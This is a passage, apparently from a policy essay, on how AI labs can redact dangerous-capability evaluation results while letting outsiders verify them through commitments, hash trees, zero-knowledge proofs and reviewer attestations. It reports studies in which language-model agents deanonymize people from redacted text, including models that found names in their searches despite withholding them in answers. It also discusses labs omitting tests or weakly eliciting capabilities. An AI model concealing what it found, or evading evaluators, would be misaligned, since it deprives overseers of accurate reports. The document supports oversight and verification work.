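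One bit of information halves the number of candidates. A detail that cuts the list from *a* to *b* gives away log₂(*a*/*b*) bits, so the category gives away log₂(60/12), or about 2.3 bits. The partner's name and the date rule out only three candidates, compared with 48 for the category, but they give away almost as much information. *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation* (Zheng, Das and colleagues, 2025) uses the same scale for posts by internet users, because losing a few candidates matters much more when few are left.

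How much a detail reveals depends on what the notice already contains. The partner's name and the date come last in the table, where they reveal 2.0 bits, but on their own they might reveal 4.3 bits by narrowing the 60 techniques to 3. In that case, a lab that removed the category and the test condition but kept the name and date would raise the number of candidates only from one to three.

The lab also can't treat the details as independent. Suppose the test condition fits 30 of the 60 techniques. If it also fit half of the 12 in the category, 6 would remain. Only 4 do, because techniques in this category work less often under that condition. Zheng and colleagues found language models making the same kind of mistake about people. Asked how many people are autistic and have social anxiety, a model multiplied the two rates as if they were unrelated, although autistic people are much more likely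 to have social anxiety.

### What four candidates have in common

If the lab leaves out the partner's name and the date, so that four candidates remain, readers may still learn what the lab was protecting. *ℓ-Diversity*, by Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, gives the example of a hospital table in which every record matches at least three others. A woman knows that her neighbour Bob is a patient, and knows his age, nationality and postcode. She finds four records that could be his, and all four patients have cancer. She learns that Bob has cancer without knowing which record is his.

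The same thing happens if all four remaining techniques exploit the same weakness in the model's safeguards. A reader can't name the technique but knows the weakness, which may be more useful to an attacker. Machanavajjhala and colleagues therefore propose ℓ-diversity, which requires each group of matching records to contain at least ℓ "well-represented" values of the sensitive property. If two of the four techniques share one weakness and the other two each exploit a different one, the group has three values. The paper's entropy measure counts them as only 2.8 because they aren't equally common. An attacker who guesses the most common weakness will be right half the time.

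An intruder facing ℓ possible values needs enough outside knowledge to rule out ℓ − 1 of them to be certain of the answer. An expert who knows that the lab fixed one of the three weaknesses last year has to rule out only one more.

Candidates in a notice are especially likely to share properties because a lab's category groups techniques that are alike. Machanavajjhala and colleagues calculate that even if a sensitive property is unrelated to the identifying details and has three possible values, all the records will have the same value by chance in about 1 in 81 groups of five. The lab should therefore list everything it wants to hide about the item, not just its name, and check whether the candidates all share any of those properties.

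A small set of candidates also protects a technique less well than it protects a patient, because an attacker can try four techniques one after another, while Bob's neighbour can't test four patients to find out which is Bob. The lab should set *k* according to how much time and effort each trial takes. Twelve candidates may be plenty if each takes months of laboratory work, but far too few if a program can check each in a minute.

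### Why nobody can be sure of k

The count of 60 depends on what the reader knows. A specialist might know that 50 of the techniques don't work on this kind of model and start with 10, which the category might narrow to 2. The partner's employees may already know the answer. Sweeney acknowledges that a data holder can't always know what each recipient knows. Machanavajjhala and colleagues add that a publisher can't release useful information and also guard against unlimited outside knowledge, since the published detail may be the one piece the intruder lacked.

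Estimates of *k* are rough even for people, whom governments count. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* says *k* is hard to estimate because the details people disclose in ordinary text have no fixed structure and depend on one another.

*Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) builds on a method from Zheng and colleagues. A language model picks out the personal details in a post, works out which depend on which, estimates how common each one is, and combines the estimates into a value for *k*. That value was within a factor of five of the researchers' own answer about 73 per cent of the time. An estimate within that margin could put a true *k* of 5 anywhere from 1 to 25.

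A lab has less data to work with, because there is no census of attack techniques. But the same study found that estimates were much less accurate when repeated attempts disagreed, so a lab can ask several experts to list the candidates separately and compare the lists. If one expert lists 60 and another lists 8, the lab should plan for a reader whose list has only 8.

### Comparing documents

Two notices that are each safe alone can together identify a withheld item. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, call this a composition attack. In their example, two hospitals in one city publish anonymised patient records. An employer knows that a 28-year-old employee went to both, and finds four records that could be hers from one hospital and six from the other. Only one diagnosis, AIDS, appears in both groups, so it must be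 hers.

Ganta and colleagues tested the attack on two census databases. They made two overlapping samples from each, anonymised the samples separately with *k* set to 5, and tried to work out the occupations of 5,000 people who were in both samples. They recovered the exact occupation for about 12 per cent of these people in one database and about 60 per cent in the other. Tables that satisfied ℓ-diversity were also vulnerable, because two groups that each contain varied values may have only one value in common.

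For a lab, the two tables might be a system card and an outside reviewer's report. If the system card narrows the withheld technique to 12 candidates and the report narrows it to 10, readers can identify it when only one candidate is on both lists. Ganta and colleagues show that differential privacy resists such attacks, since its guarantee holds whatever else the intruder knows. But differential privacy works by adding noise, and a lab can't add noise to a partner's name without making the notice false.

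Readers can compare averages in the same way. Suppose a lab reports a mean score of 58 per cent over five equally weighted areas. It then withholds one area as too sensitive, and its next report on the same model gives a mean of 50 per cent over the other four. The five scores add up to 5 × 58 = 290 and the four add up to 4 × 50 = 200, so the model scored 290 − 200 = 90 per cent in the withheld area.

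Rounding both means to the nearest whole per cent hardly hides the missing score, which would still be between 85.5 and 94.5 per cent, or 35, 36 or 37 tasks on a 40-task test. The lab would do better to keep reporting the five-area mean and never publish the four-area one. National Records of Scotland's *Disclosure Control* describes a similar precaution for the Scottish census, which uses only one set of small areas because readers could subtract the figures for one set from those for an overlapping set.

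The problem is harder when different organisations hold the same material. Sweeney mentions that the US Departments of Defense and Energy declassified papers from joint projects differently, so a reader could reconstruct the whole original from the two partial releases. A lab, its outside evaluator and a government institute could easily make the same mistake by withholding different details of a single test.

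Before publishing a notice, a lab should compare it with at least the following:

- **Drafts and corrected versions.** Anyone who saved the earlier copy can see exactly what changed. A changelog that says "we removed a reference to a partner" also tells readers where to look.
- **Reviewers' reports.** An evaluator may describe the same gap in different words, and each description rules out different candidates.
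- **Government filings.** Securities and safety laws require different disclosures from a system card, often on different dates. Anthropic's share-sale filing, for example, disclosed more about its research threshold than its August risk report had.
- **Job notices.** If a lab advertises for a specialist in one narrow field a month after withholding a result, readers may connect the two.

Even the layout of a redacted document can leak text, because the size and position of a gap limit what could have filled it.

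### Testing a notice before release

Statistical offices sometimes test their data protections by asking people to try to break them. *Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census* (Tudor, Cornish and Spicer, 2013) describes one such test and notes that a theoretical estimate of risk often doesn't satisfy a court when an office refuses a freedom-of-information request. A lab could likewise use a test both to find out whether a notice is safe and to justify a redaction to a regulator.

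The UK's data protection regulator recommends a similar exercise, the motivated intruder test, as a starting point. SCL's *ICO publishes anonymisation guidance* describes the intruder as a determined person with access to resources. According to the law firm Boyes Turner, the intruder may also question people who know the subject. ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* asks organisations to consider the means someone is "reasonably likely" to use, given the cost, time and technology involved, but not every theoretical possibility. A lab should be stricter if the withheld item could contribute to mass harm, and should assume the intruder is an expert.

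The ten-field record for area B reveals no more about the score than its table does, but its approval field lets anyone find out who knows the exact score. It lists the approver as "our head of safety policy", a role that only one person holds. "A senior employee who does not decide on releases" would be safer.

The same ten fields are riskier when the protected item is a technique. In the next table, the lab adds them one at a time to the notice with 60 candidates.

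| Field | Draft wording | Candidates left | What the lab should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | "We withheld one technique." | 60 | Keep |
| Place | "It concerns area B." | 12 | Keep if 12 is enough; otherwise name only the chapter |
| Operation | "We removed the description." | 12 | Keep |
| Reason | "Security." | 12 | Keep |
| Extent | "One technique, in one paragraph." | 12 | Keep |
| Parameters | "We removed the prompts and the web-search settings." | 4 | Write "all instructions" |
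| Direction of change | "The safeguards look stronger than they are." | 4 | Keep |
| Effect on the conclusions | "It did not change our threshold determination." | 4 | Keep |
| Approval and checking | A named partner "found it in March and agrees with this account." | 1 | Write "an outside tester agrees" |
| Review date | "In June, when we expect to finish the fix." | 1 | Use the same review date for all such items |

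The changes bring the number of candidates back to 12. Readers lose the test condition and the date, which matter little to most of them, and the partner's name, which matters more because an unnamed tester is hard to trust. The lab can recover some of that trust by listing all its outside partners without saying who tested what, provided the list is long enough to hide which partner ran this test.

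A full release test could go as follows:

1. The lab writes down the protected item, every property of it that must stay hidden, and the smallest acceptable number of candidates.
2. Experts who haven't seen the result list the candidates separately. The lab works with the shortest credible list, after checking that it contains the true item.
3. The lab adds the fields one at a time. After each, it counts the remaining candidates and checks what they have in common. It also tries the most specific fields on their own.
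4. A domain expert who doesn't know the answer gets the draft notice, the lab's other public documents and several days. The expert ranks the candidates and marks the words that helped most.
5. The lab makes those words vaguer or drops the field, then repeats the test with a different expert.

The expert's ranking is more useful than a single guess, which may be right by luck. If the expert gave the true technique a 2 per cent chance before reading the notice and a 40 per cent chance afterwards, the notice has failed, even if the expert ranks another technique higher.

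The lab should also choose wording that it would have used for any of the candidates, so that vagueness isn't itself a clue.

A lab should repeat the test before publishing anything else about the same item, because it can't recall a notice that people have already copied. The ICO's guidance requires organisations to keep their decisions under review as technology changes, and Boyes Turner notes that a newly released dataset can also make a reassessment necessary.

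### Language models as test intruders

A lab could also give the notice to a language model with web access and ask it to identify the item. Recent studies suggest that such models are good at this, at least when the target is a person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues summarised the posts of 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their real identities, and removed the names and links. An AI agent correctly identified 226 of the users (67 per cent) and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

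The researchers acknowledge that people who link to their own LinkedIn pages are easier to find than most. In a more realistic trial, the agent tried to identify 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published. The researchers judged that it got 9 right, but they had no list of the scientists' real identities to check against.

AI models can still identify the subject of a text after names are removed. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated interviews based on public facts about 822 real people, so they knew the right answers. They then masked named entities, such as people and places, in 143 interviews whose subjects at least one model had already identified. For 85 per cent of these, at least one of 12 model set-ups still identified the subject, using combinations of ordinary details such as a job description, a project and a time span. A notice that combines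 a category, a test condition and a date could identify a withheld result in the same way.

Readers can also infer business and government secrets from text after simple masking. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) tested redaction on 514 texts, mostly emails from the energy company Enron and from Hillary Clinton's time as secretary of state. Masking sensitive words removed only 36 to 52 per cent of the sensitive facts that a reader could infer. The most protective method, in which a model rewrote each text twice, removed 81 per cent but kept only 38 per cent of the harmless facts.

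*SurrogateShield* (2026), however, reports a small trial in which a model recovered only 1.5 per cent of the values behind visible placeholders, and none when realistic substitutes were used instead. But a substitute is a false value, so a lab that put one in a notice would mislead honest readers.

The results depend heavily on what the intruder can read. In *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, Charpentier and Lison (2025) asked a small model to fill in masked details in European court judgments. It recovered about 15 per cent of them with general background documents and up to 57 per cent when it could search the original judgments. A lab should therefore give its test intruder everything a well-placed reader might have, including scientific papers and the lab's own old reports.

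A model that gives no answer may still have found one. When Wen and Li instructed the models not to identify anyone, average accuracy fell from 75 to 22 per cent. But in 37 per cent of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had found it. One model named nobody, but its searches found the right person in 62 per cent of the interviews. A lab that tests a notice by reading only the final answers could mistake a refusal for evidence that the notice is safe. It should also read the search logs and use a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

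The lab also needs to decide where to run the test. In *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, Larooij and Graus (2026) used a small model on their own hardware, noting that agencies often can't send uncleared documents to an outside company's model for legal or political reasons. An AI lab can use its own best model, but if that model searches the web, its queries go to someone else, and a query that contains the right guess may reveal what was withheld. For the most sensitive items, the lab should have the model search a stored collection of documents instead.

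Models can also help with the rewriting. *Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks* (2024) describes a method that generates several true but broader replacements for a detail, then picks one by testing whether a model can guess the original. This suits notices better than substituting false details because the notice stays true.

None of these studies tested notices about dangerous capabilities. A person leaves traces all over the web, whereas a technique from an unpublished test may leave none, so a model might do worse at finding it. But there may be far fewer plausible techniques than plausible people. A lab should treat a correct identification as proof that the notice needs changing, but the model's failure to identify the technique as weak evidence that the notice is safe. The lab still needs the human expert, who may know things that aren't written down.

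A failed attempt to identify what was withheld also goes out of date quickly. Using web search, GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, identified 42 per cent of the subjects of the 143 interviews before masking. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95 per cent at its highest reasoning setting. Later models may be able to work out what a notice withheld even if current ones can't, and the lab can't take the notice back.

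### When the lab can disclose only existence and materiality

Sometimes even naming the category leaves too few candidates, or leaves several that all share the property the lab wants to hide. The lab should then say only that it withheld something and that the omission affects a claim in the report: "We withheld one finding. Readers cannot fully assess our claim about safeguards without it." If all 60 techniques bear on that claim, this notice rules out none of them, but honest readers still learn which claim to treat with caution. METR did something similar in November, when it kept some descriptions vague because clear ones would have revealed the redacted evidence.

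Even saying whether the missing information is material can reveal too much before the lab has announced whether the model crossed the capability threshold. If the lab has to delay that announcement while it secures the model, it can disclose only that something is missing.

In a few cases, even that is too much:

- **There is only one candidate from the start.** If readers know that a lab tested a single outside company's software this quarter, "we withheld one finding from this quarter's tests" tells them that the software has a flaw.
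- **An attacker could act on the news before the lab can respond,** as with an unfixed way around a named safeguard.
- **The notice would warn someone under investigation.** An intruder at a test site who learns that the lab has withheld an incident there may destroy the evidence.

The lab can then rely on a standing notice and publish a specific one once the danger has passed. Meanwhile, it shouldn't publish a conclusion that the withheld information contradicts. For example, if it knows of an unfixed way around its safeguards, it can't honestly call them adequate. It should leave that conclusion out or postpone the report, even though readers may notice and wonder why.

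## How can outsiders check results they are not allowed to see?

Readers can doubt a withheld result in several ways, and each doubt needs a different check. In the area B example, the lab publishes "24 or more" and withholds the exact score, 31. A reader could doubt that the score exists, suspect that the lab changed it after grading, or think that "24 or more" describes it badly. A reader who accepts the score and its description could still disagree with the lab's conclusion about the model.

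| Claim | What can support it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The result exists | A reviewer who saw the graded answers | Whether the reviewer saw everything |
| Nobody has changed it since | A cryptographic commitment | Whether it was right to begin with |
| The notice describes it fairly | A zero-knowledge proof for simple facts, a reviewer for the rest | Whether the notice leaves out something important |
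| The conclusion follows from it | A qualified reviewer, or publication of the evidence | Whether other experts would agree |

Cryptography can reliably show that nobody has changed a file, but it can't help outsiders judge whether a model is safe. Most of the techniques below are decades old and were developed for other purposes. No standard requires labs to apply them to dangerous-capability results.

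### Committing to a score

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope that the lab hands over on the day it grades the test. The lab can't change the contents, and nobody else can read them until the lab opens it. Labs can make one with a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a 64-character string. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows how to find two different files with the same hash, or how to recover a file from its hash except by guessing.

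If the lab publishes the hash of a bare test score between 0 and 40, an intruder can find the score by hashing each possible number until one matches. A laptop can try all 41 in far less than a second. Adding words such as "area B, safeguards off" hardly helps, because the intruder can guess those too.

The lab therefore needs to mix in a long random value:

1. It writes the record, "Area B, safeguards off, 31 of 40".
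2. It draws a random 256-bit number *r*, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values.
3. It calculates *c* = SHA-256(*r* ‖ record), where ‖ means joining the two together.
4. It publishes *c* in a place that fixes the date, and keeps *r* and the record.
5. To open the commitment, it gives *r* and the record to a reviewer, who repeats the calculation and checks that the answer is *c*.

The intruder now has to guess *r* as well as the score, which is practically impossible. The lab can't later claim that the score was 19, because it would have to find a different *r* that gives the same *c*. The date of *c* is easy to establish. In 1995 the company Surety began printing a weekly hash in the classified advertisements of the *New York Times*, and nobody can alter those newspapers now.

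If a lab uses the same *r* for areas A and B and later opens area A, an intruder who learns *r* needs at most 41 guesses to find the score for area B. A dishonest lab could publish one commitment to 31 and another to 19, then open whichever suits it, so all commitments must appear in a single numbered list. A lab that loses *r* can't open its commitments, and a lab could also falsely claim to have lost it. Depositing *r* and the record with an outside party solves both problems, but means one more organisation knows the score.

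A commitment proves that a file existed on a certain date. The lab could have put a false score in the file, but it would have had to start lying on the day of grading, before it knew who would ask or what would look suspicious.

### A tree of planned evaluations

A lab has to commit to its test plans before it starts testing, because outsiders can't use commitments to results to detect a test that went badly and was never mentioned.

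Suppose a lab plans eight evaluations. For each, it writes a short record giving the test's name, the number of tasks, the model version, the effort it will put into elicitation and the alarm level. It hashes each record together with a fresh random value. Then it joins the eight hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating the process until one hash remains. The lab publishes this final hash, called the root of a hash tree, along with the number of evaluations.

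In the system card, the lab prints all eight of the original hashes and opens six of the records. Anyone can rebuild the root from the eight hashes. If the lab drops one or swaps in an easier test, the rebuilt root won't match the original. Readers can also see that two records remain unopened.

With only eight evaluations, the lab could have published the eight hashes in advance without building a tree. The tree is more useful for long lists and for proving something about one entry. To prove that the third evaluation was in the plan, the lab gives a regulator that record and three other hashes, which together are enough to rebuild the root. With 1,000 evaluations, it would need to supply only ten hashes.

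If the lab decides after testing which records to open, a closed record suggests a bad result. The lab should therefore add its rule for withholding to the tree before testing and open that record in the system card, so that readers can see the rule came before the results.

The number of evaluations may be sensitive. The lab could hide it by adding dummy records, but this would defeat the purpose of the tree because readers couldn't tell a dummy from a real test that the lab wants to hide.

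A tree also can't reveal tests that the lab left off the list. The lab might try out an early version of the model, learn where it is dangerously good, and leave out the tests that would show this. Only someone inside the lab could notice. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for having evaluators inside companies during training, because tests on the finished model could not have caught recent incidents that began much earlier in development. These evaluators could also compare the list of planned evaluations with the ones staff are actually running.

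Above all, none of this shows that the lab did the evaluation well. A lab could commit to a score of 9 out of 40 after one afternoon of prompting, and the commitment would still check out mathematically. Recording the planned effort helps a little, because the lab can't later claim that it had planned a month of work.

### Signatures that survive redaction

An ordinary digital signature covers an exact file. If an outside reviewer reads and signs a lab's full report, and the lab then removes even one word for the public version, readers of that version can't verify the signature.

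Cryptographers devised redactable signatures for this purpose in the early 2000s. The lab splits the report into blocks, such as sentences and table cells, and hashes each block with its own random value. It builds a tree from the hashes, and the reviewer signs the root. To redact a block, the lab replaces it with its hash. The lab publishes the random values for the visible blocks, so a reader can hash those blocks, combine the results with the hashes of the redacted ones, rebuild the root and check the signature. If the signature is valid, the visible text is unchanged from what the reviewer signed, and a hash marks the place of each redacted block.

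METR had to compare two versions of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report to confirm that the company had marked every removal. If Anthropic had used a redactable signature, which leaves a hash in place of each removed passage, any reader could have confirmed this. A hash is the same length whether it covers one word or a whole page, so it reveals less about how much was removed than a black bar does. Some redactable signatures allow removals that leave no trace, and labs should avoid those.

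The method can also handle altered figures. The original that the reviewer signs must contain both the exact score, such as "31", and the blurred one, "24 or more", in separate blocks. The lab then publishes the blurred score and replaces the exact one with its hash.

### Proving a fact about a hidden score

A lab can also use a zero-knowledge proof to prove a statement about a protected score without revealing the score. The proof shows readers that the statement is true and reveals nothing else about the hidden data. These proofs usually involve difficult mathematics, but a simpler method that uses only hashes illustrates the idea.

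Suppose a lab wants to prove that a score of 31 is at least 24 without revealing the score. A reviewer who has seen the score picks a random value *s* and hashes it 31 times in a row. The reviewer signs the final value, *c*, and gives *s* to the lab. The lab hashes *s* 7 times and publishes the result. Readers hash that result another 24 times and get *c*, which proves that the score is at least 24. They can't tell how many hashes came before, so they don't learn how far above 24 the score is. The lab couldn't claim a score of 32, because it would need a value that hashes to *s*, and nobody can run a hash backwards.

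This supports the claim that "24 or more" is a fair description, but readers must still trust that the reviewer started from the right score. A full zero-knowledge evaluation would remove much of the need for that trust. The lab would commit to the model's weights, the tasks and the answer key. It would then run the model and prove that each answer came from those weights and that a fixed grading program gives those answers a total score of at least 24. Readers could check the proof without seeing the weights, tasks or answers.

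In 2024, Tobin South and colleagues showed how to do this for a model with secret weights on a public dataset. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues wrote in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that such tools still had to become more efficient on large computations before anyone could rely on them at scale. They also objected that secure enclaves, protected hardware that can run a test on secret material, still required all the parties to be online at the same time.

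Such proofs now take far less computation than they did. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that the system generates proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, at 110 tokens per second on a single H100 chip. At that speed, one chip could prove 40 answers of 10,000 tokens each in about an hour. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the overhead is 70 to 95 times the computation needed to run the model. That is far too much for a chatbot with a billion users, but manageable for a 40-task test that decides whether a model goes on sale.

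FlashProve is a prototype that Anthropic built mainly to let users check that nobody has swapped or tampered with the model they are talking to. Proving a dangerous-capability score also requires proving the grading, which is easy for multiple-choice questions and harder for essays, where the grader may be another model. This kind of proof can't cover grading by a biologist, because a person's judgment is not a program. It also can't cover uplift studies with human participants or long agent runs in which the model uses the live internet.

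Even a perfect proof of a low score could mislead, because the lab might have tested the version of the model that refuses dangerous questions or used prompts that get poor work out of it. The proof would show only that these weights gave these answers to these prompts. A claim that a model lacks an ability depends mostly on whether better prompts would also have failed, which the proof couldn't show.

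### Letting some people read the original

Most of what readers want to know about a withheld result therefore comes down to somebody's judgement, and the person judging has to see the material. Charnock and colleagues sort outside access to a model into three levels:

- With black-box access, evaluators can question the model and see its outputs, and the company tells them very little else.
- With grey-box access, they also get some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to each word, and substantial information about it.
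- With white-box access, they can examine and retrain the model, and get comprehensive information, which can include training data and the company's own test results.

Checking a withheld score depends more on access to the lab's information than on access to the model. An evaluator with black-box access can run new tests but can't tell whether the lab's own score is accurate. Evaluators also need enough time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they describe longer evaluations of more than 20 working days.

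A regulator has an advantage over a hired reviewer because the company can't dismiss it. The EU's AI Office already receives full model reports, but it also needs staff who can find mistakes in them.

Circulating the real result widely inside the company takes fewer resources than either, and any lab could start immediately. If several hundred employees know the real result and then read the public version, a misleading notice becomes hard to sustain. Anthropic let its technical staff read the full text of the pilot report. California also protects employees in safety roles from retaliation if they report a serious catastrophic danger. Employees still have reasons to keep quiet, including their jobs and often their shares. A lab also shouldn't share a working protocol with hundreds of people, though it can share a score.

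Biologists have tried a more careful arrangement. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues published a study in *Science* of the software that DNA-synthesis companies use to spot dangerous orders. They used AI protein-design tools to rewrite the sequences of known harmful proteins, and the screening software often missed the new versions. They then worked with the software's developers on a patch, but the patched software still missed about 3 per cent, on average, of the designs most likely to keep working.

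The full data would have shown readers how to evade the screening, but without it other scientists couldn't check or build on the work. The researchers sorted their data and code into tiers by hazard and let a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), control access. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use. Experts review each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement before they receive anything. Under the arrangement, material can be declassified once the danger has passed, and another organisation would take over if IBBIS closes.

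A lab could treat area B the same way. Everyone would see "24 or more", registered researchers could get the exact scores, vetted biologists could read transcripts without the protocol steps, and a few reviewers could read everything. The most valuable feature to copy is having an outside body decide who gets access. A lab that decided on applications itself could reject its critics and cite safety as the reason.

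The study protected sequences and methods while publishing its main finding, that the screening had a gap. Sequences and methods are much easier to protect than a finding such as an exact score, which a researcher with access can reveal in one casual remark.

### The terms of a credible attestation

An attestation is a reviewer's public statement about material the public can't see. Its value depends heavily on what the company allowed the reviewer to say. As Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges, there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Each agreement therefore sets its own terms.

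The most detailed public terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), are Apollo Research's for a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It will also list the questions it couldn't assess.

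Apollo's terms on conversations are stricter. It can't publish anything based on what employees told it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This gives OpenAI a lot of power over whether awkward remarks are published. But if OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. A reviewer in that position can publish a conclusion but may be unable to publish the evidence for it.

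Taken together, the agreements so far suggest what readers should look for in an attestation:

- The reviewer chose what to examine. A reviewer who reads only the documents that the lab selected can vouch for those documents and little else.
- It says what the reviewer saw and didn't see, and which conclusions rest on unpublished evidence. METR tries to do both in its reviews, down to listing a draft of an internal Anthropic review among its evidence.
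- The company can remove details that would cause harm, but can't remove a finding because it is embarrassing.
- The reviewer can say that redactions occurred and whether they mattered, in words that the company doesn't approve.
- The reviewer can say that the work ended early. METR's multi-company pilot failed this condition, since participants could leave silently.
- It discloses money, free access and personal ties.

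The most important right for reviewers to secure is the right to say that redactions occurred and mattered. Without it, a reviewer who loses their best evidence to the company's redactions must either present the weakened case as complete or refuse to publish. Ideally, reviewers would always state whether there were redactions that mattered, even when there were no redactions at all.

For area B, an attestation that meets these conditions could read:

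> We regraded all 40 answers from the original transcripts and found that the model solved at least 24 tasks. The score matches the commitment that the lab published on the day of the test. The lab spent three weeks trying to draw out the model's abilities, which we consider adequate. We did not see how the lab trained the model. We removed one paragraph from this statement at the lab's request, and the removal does not affect our conclusions. The lab did not approve our wording and did not pay us.

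The sentence about the three weeks is the one that no commitment or proof could replace.

### Should the evidence itself be public?

Even with a good attestation, the public must accept someone else's judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this is the wrong goal, at least where the risk is that humans lose control of AI. Cotra works at METR, so this is an argument about the purpose of evaluators from someone within the profession.

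Cotra thinks it is too early to talk about auditing and verifying. An auditor needs a precise claim and an agreed way to test it, but companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to verify or disprove, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Cotra therefore argues that outside investigators should work like scientists, producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Readers would have to trust the investigators' honesty, but not their judgement on hard scientific questions.

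Cotra expects three benefits. Companies would learn about each other's safety methods in enough detail to try them, which rarely happens privately because sharing with competitors is socially and legally difficult. Scientists outside the industry, who gain much less from speed, could help set standards. The public could also tell good evaluators from bad or overly friendly ones, which is almost impossible if evaluators publish only a verdict.

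Cotra concedes that evaluators can't be fully transparent, because they have limited time and must work around redactions. METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face came with an appendix on its methods, but not its prompts or code. Cotra still thinks the investigation came close to full transparency, and tells careful readers that "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine."

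By contrast, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published three weeks later, starts with what the company can't publish. Anthropic says that some information relevant to its safety work would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. Instead of publishing everything, it gives outside evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. It wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does.

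Cotra wants evaluators inside companies, and Anthropic wants them to publish evidence, but the two positions overlap more than these starting points suggest. Anthropic's case is stronger for a withheld biology score. The claim is precise enough that a reviewer can verify it by regrading 40 answers, without settling any deep scientific dispute, and publishing the answers might help someone build a weapon. Cotra's argument wasn't meant for this case and doesn't really apply to it.

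It is much stronger for evidence about the pace of AI research or a model's tendency to deceive. In these cases the dispute is over the reasoning, and readers can't take part without seeing the evidence. Commercial harm is also the reason companies mostly give for withholding these results. After Anthropic's redactions in November, METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed gave the public the kind of verdict Cotra had warned about. A company that relies on embedded evaluators for such questions should have to explain, item by item, why other scientists can't see what the evaluators saw.

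### Dependence, expertise and the cost of more readers

Reviewers need companies more than companies need any particular reviewer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that METR's need for good working relationships affected the design of the exercise, including the silent exit, as well as smaller decisions. The companies had no right to approve the report, but METR still softened it slightly. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, let some interesting supporting details be removed without noting the removal, and sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

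*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and the two are too close socially. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to step aside.

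Gyges is right that an evaluator a company can dismiss isn't a regulator, whatever access it has. But an attestation can be worth reading even if the evaluator has no authority over the company, and METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic in ways that a captive reviewer would have avoided. METR's funding also helps, because it relies on donations, and it promises to disclose any conflict of interest that it can't remove. According to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, it takes no payment for assessing companies, although they give it model access and free usage, which it would not want to lose.

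Accenture's position is different because it is investing alongside Anthropic. Each company expects to put at least $1 billion over five years into building capacity for independent evaluation, and Anthropic admits that there is no settled system for funding such work. A levy on all the labs, paid out by a body that none of them controls, would be better than a partnership between an evaluator and the lab it evaluates.

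An independent reviewer is of little use without expertise in the area being tested. METR's reviews concern sabotage and automated research, and expertise in those doesn't qualify a reviewer to judge whether a model's answer about a virus would work. For area B, a lab needs biologists, and Anthropic says it is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, considers expertise and repeatable tests important alongside access. A second reviewer who can repeat a test is good protection against a first reviewer who is mistaken or too friendly with the lab.

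But each additional reader makes a leak more likely. Suppose each person who knows a protected item has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it or losing it to a hacker in a given year. With 10 readers, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent, and with 100 it is 63 per cent. Evaluators are obvious targets, and METR (2026) reported two security incidents from the first half of the year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody got any sensitive information, but it counted both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

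Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work for several labs may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. They list precautions from other industries, such as reading rooms on the company's premises, accounts that expire automatically, and logs of who opened what. A reviewer can regrade 40 answers in a reading room without taking any of them away. METR's team at Anthropic works on the company's own equipment, which keeps the material with the company but also lets it watch what the reviewers look at.

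At METR, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and even among themselves they call it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda" (METR, 2026). New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR's policy also warns them against confirming that METR does *not* have access to something, because a later refusal to comment would then suggest that it does.
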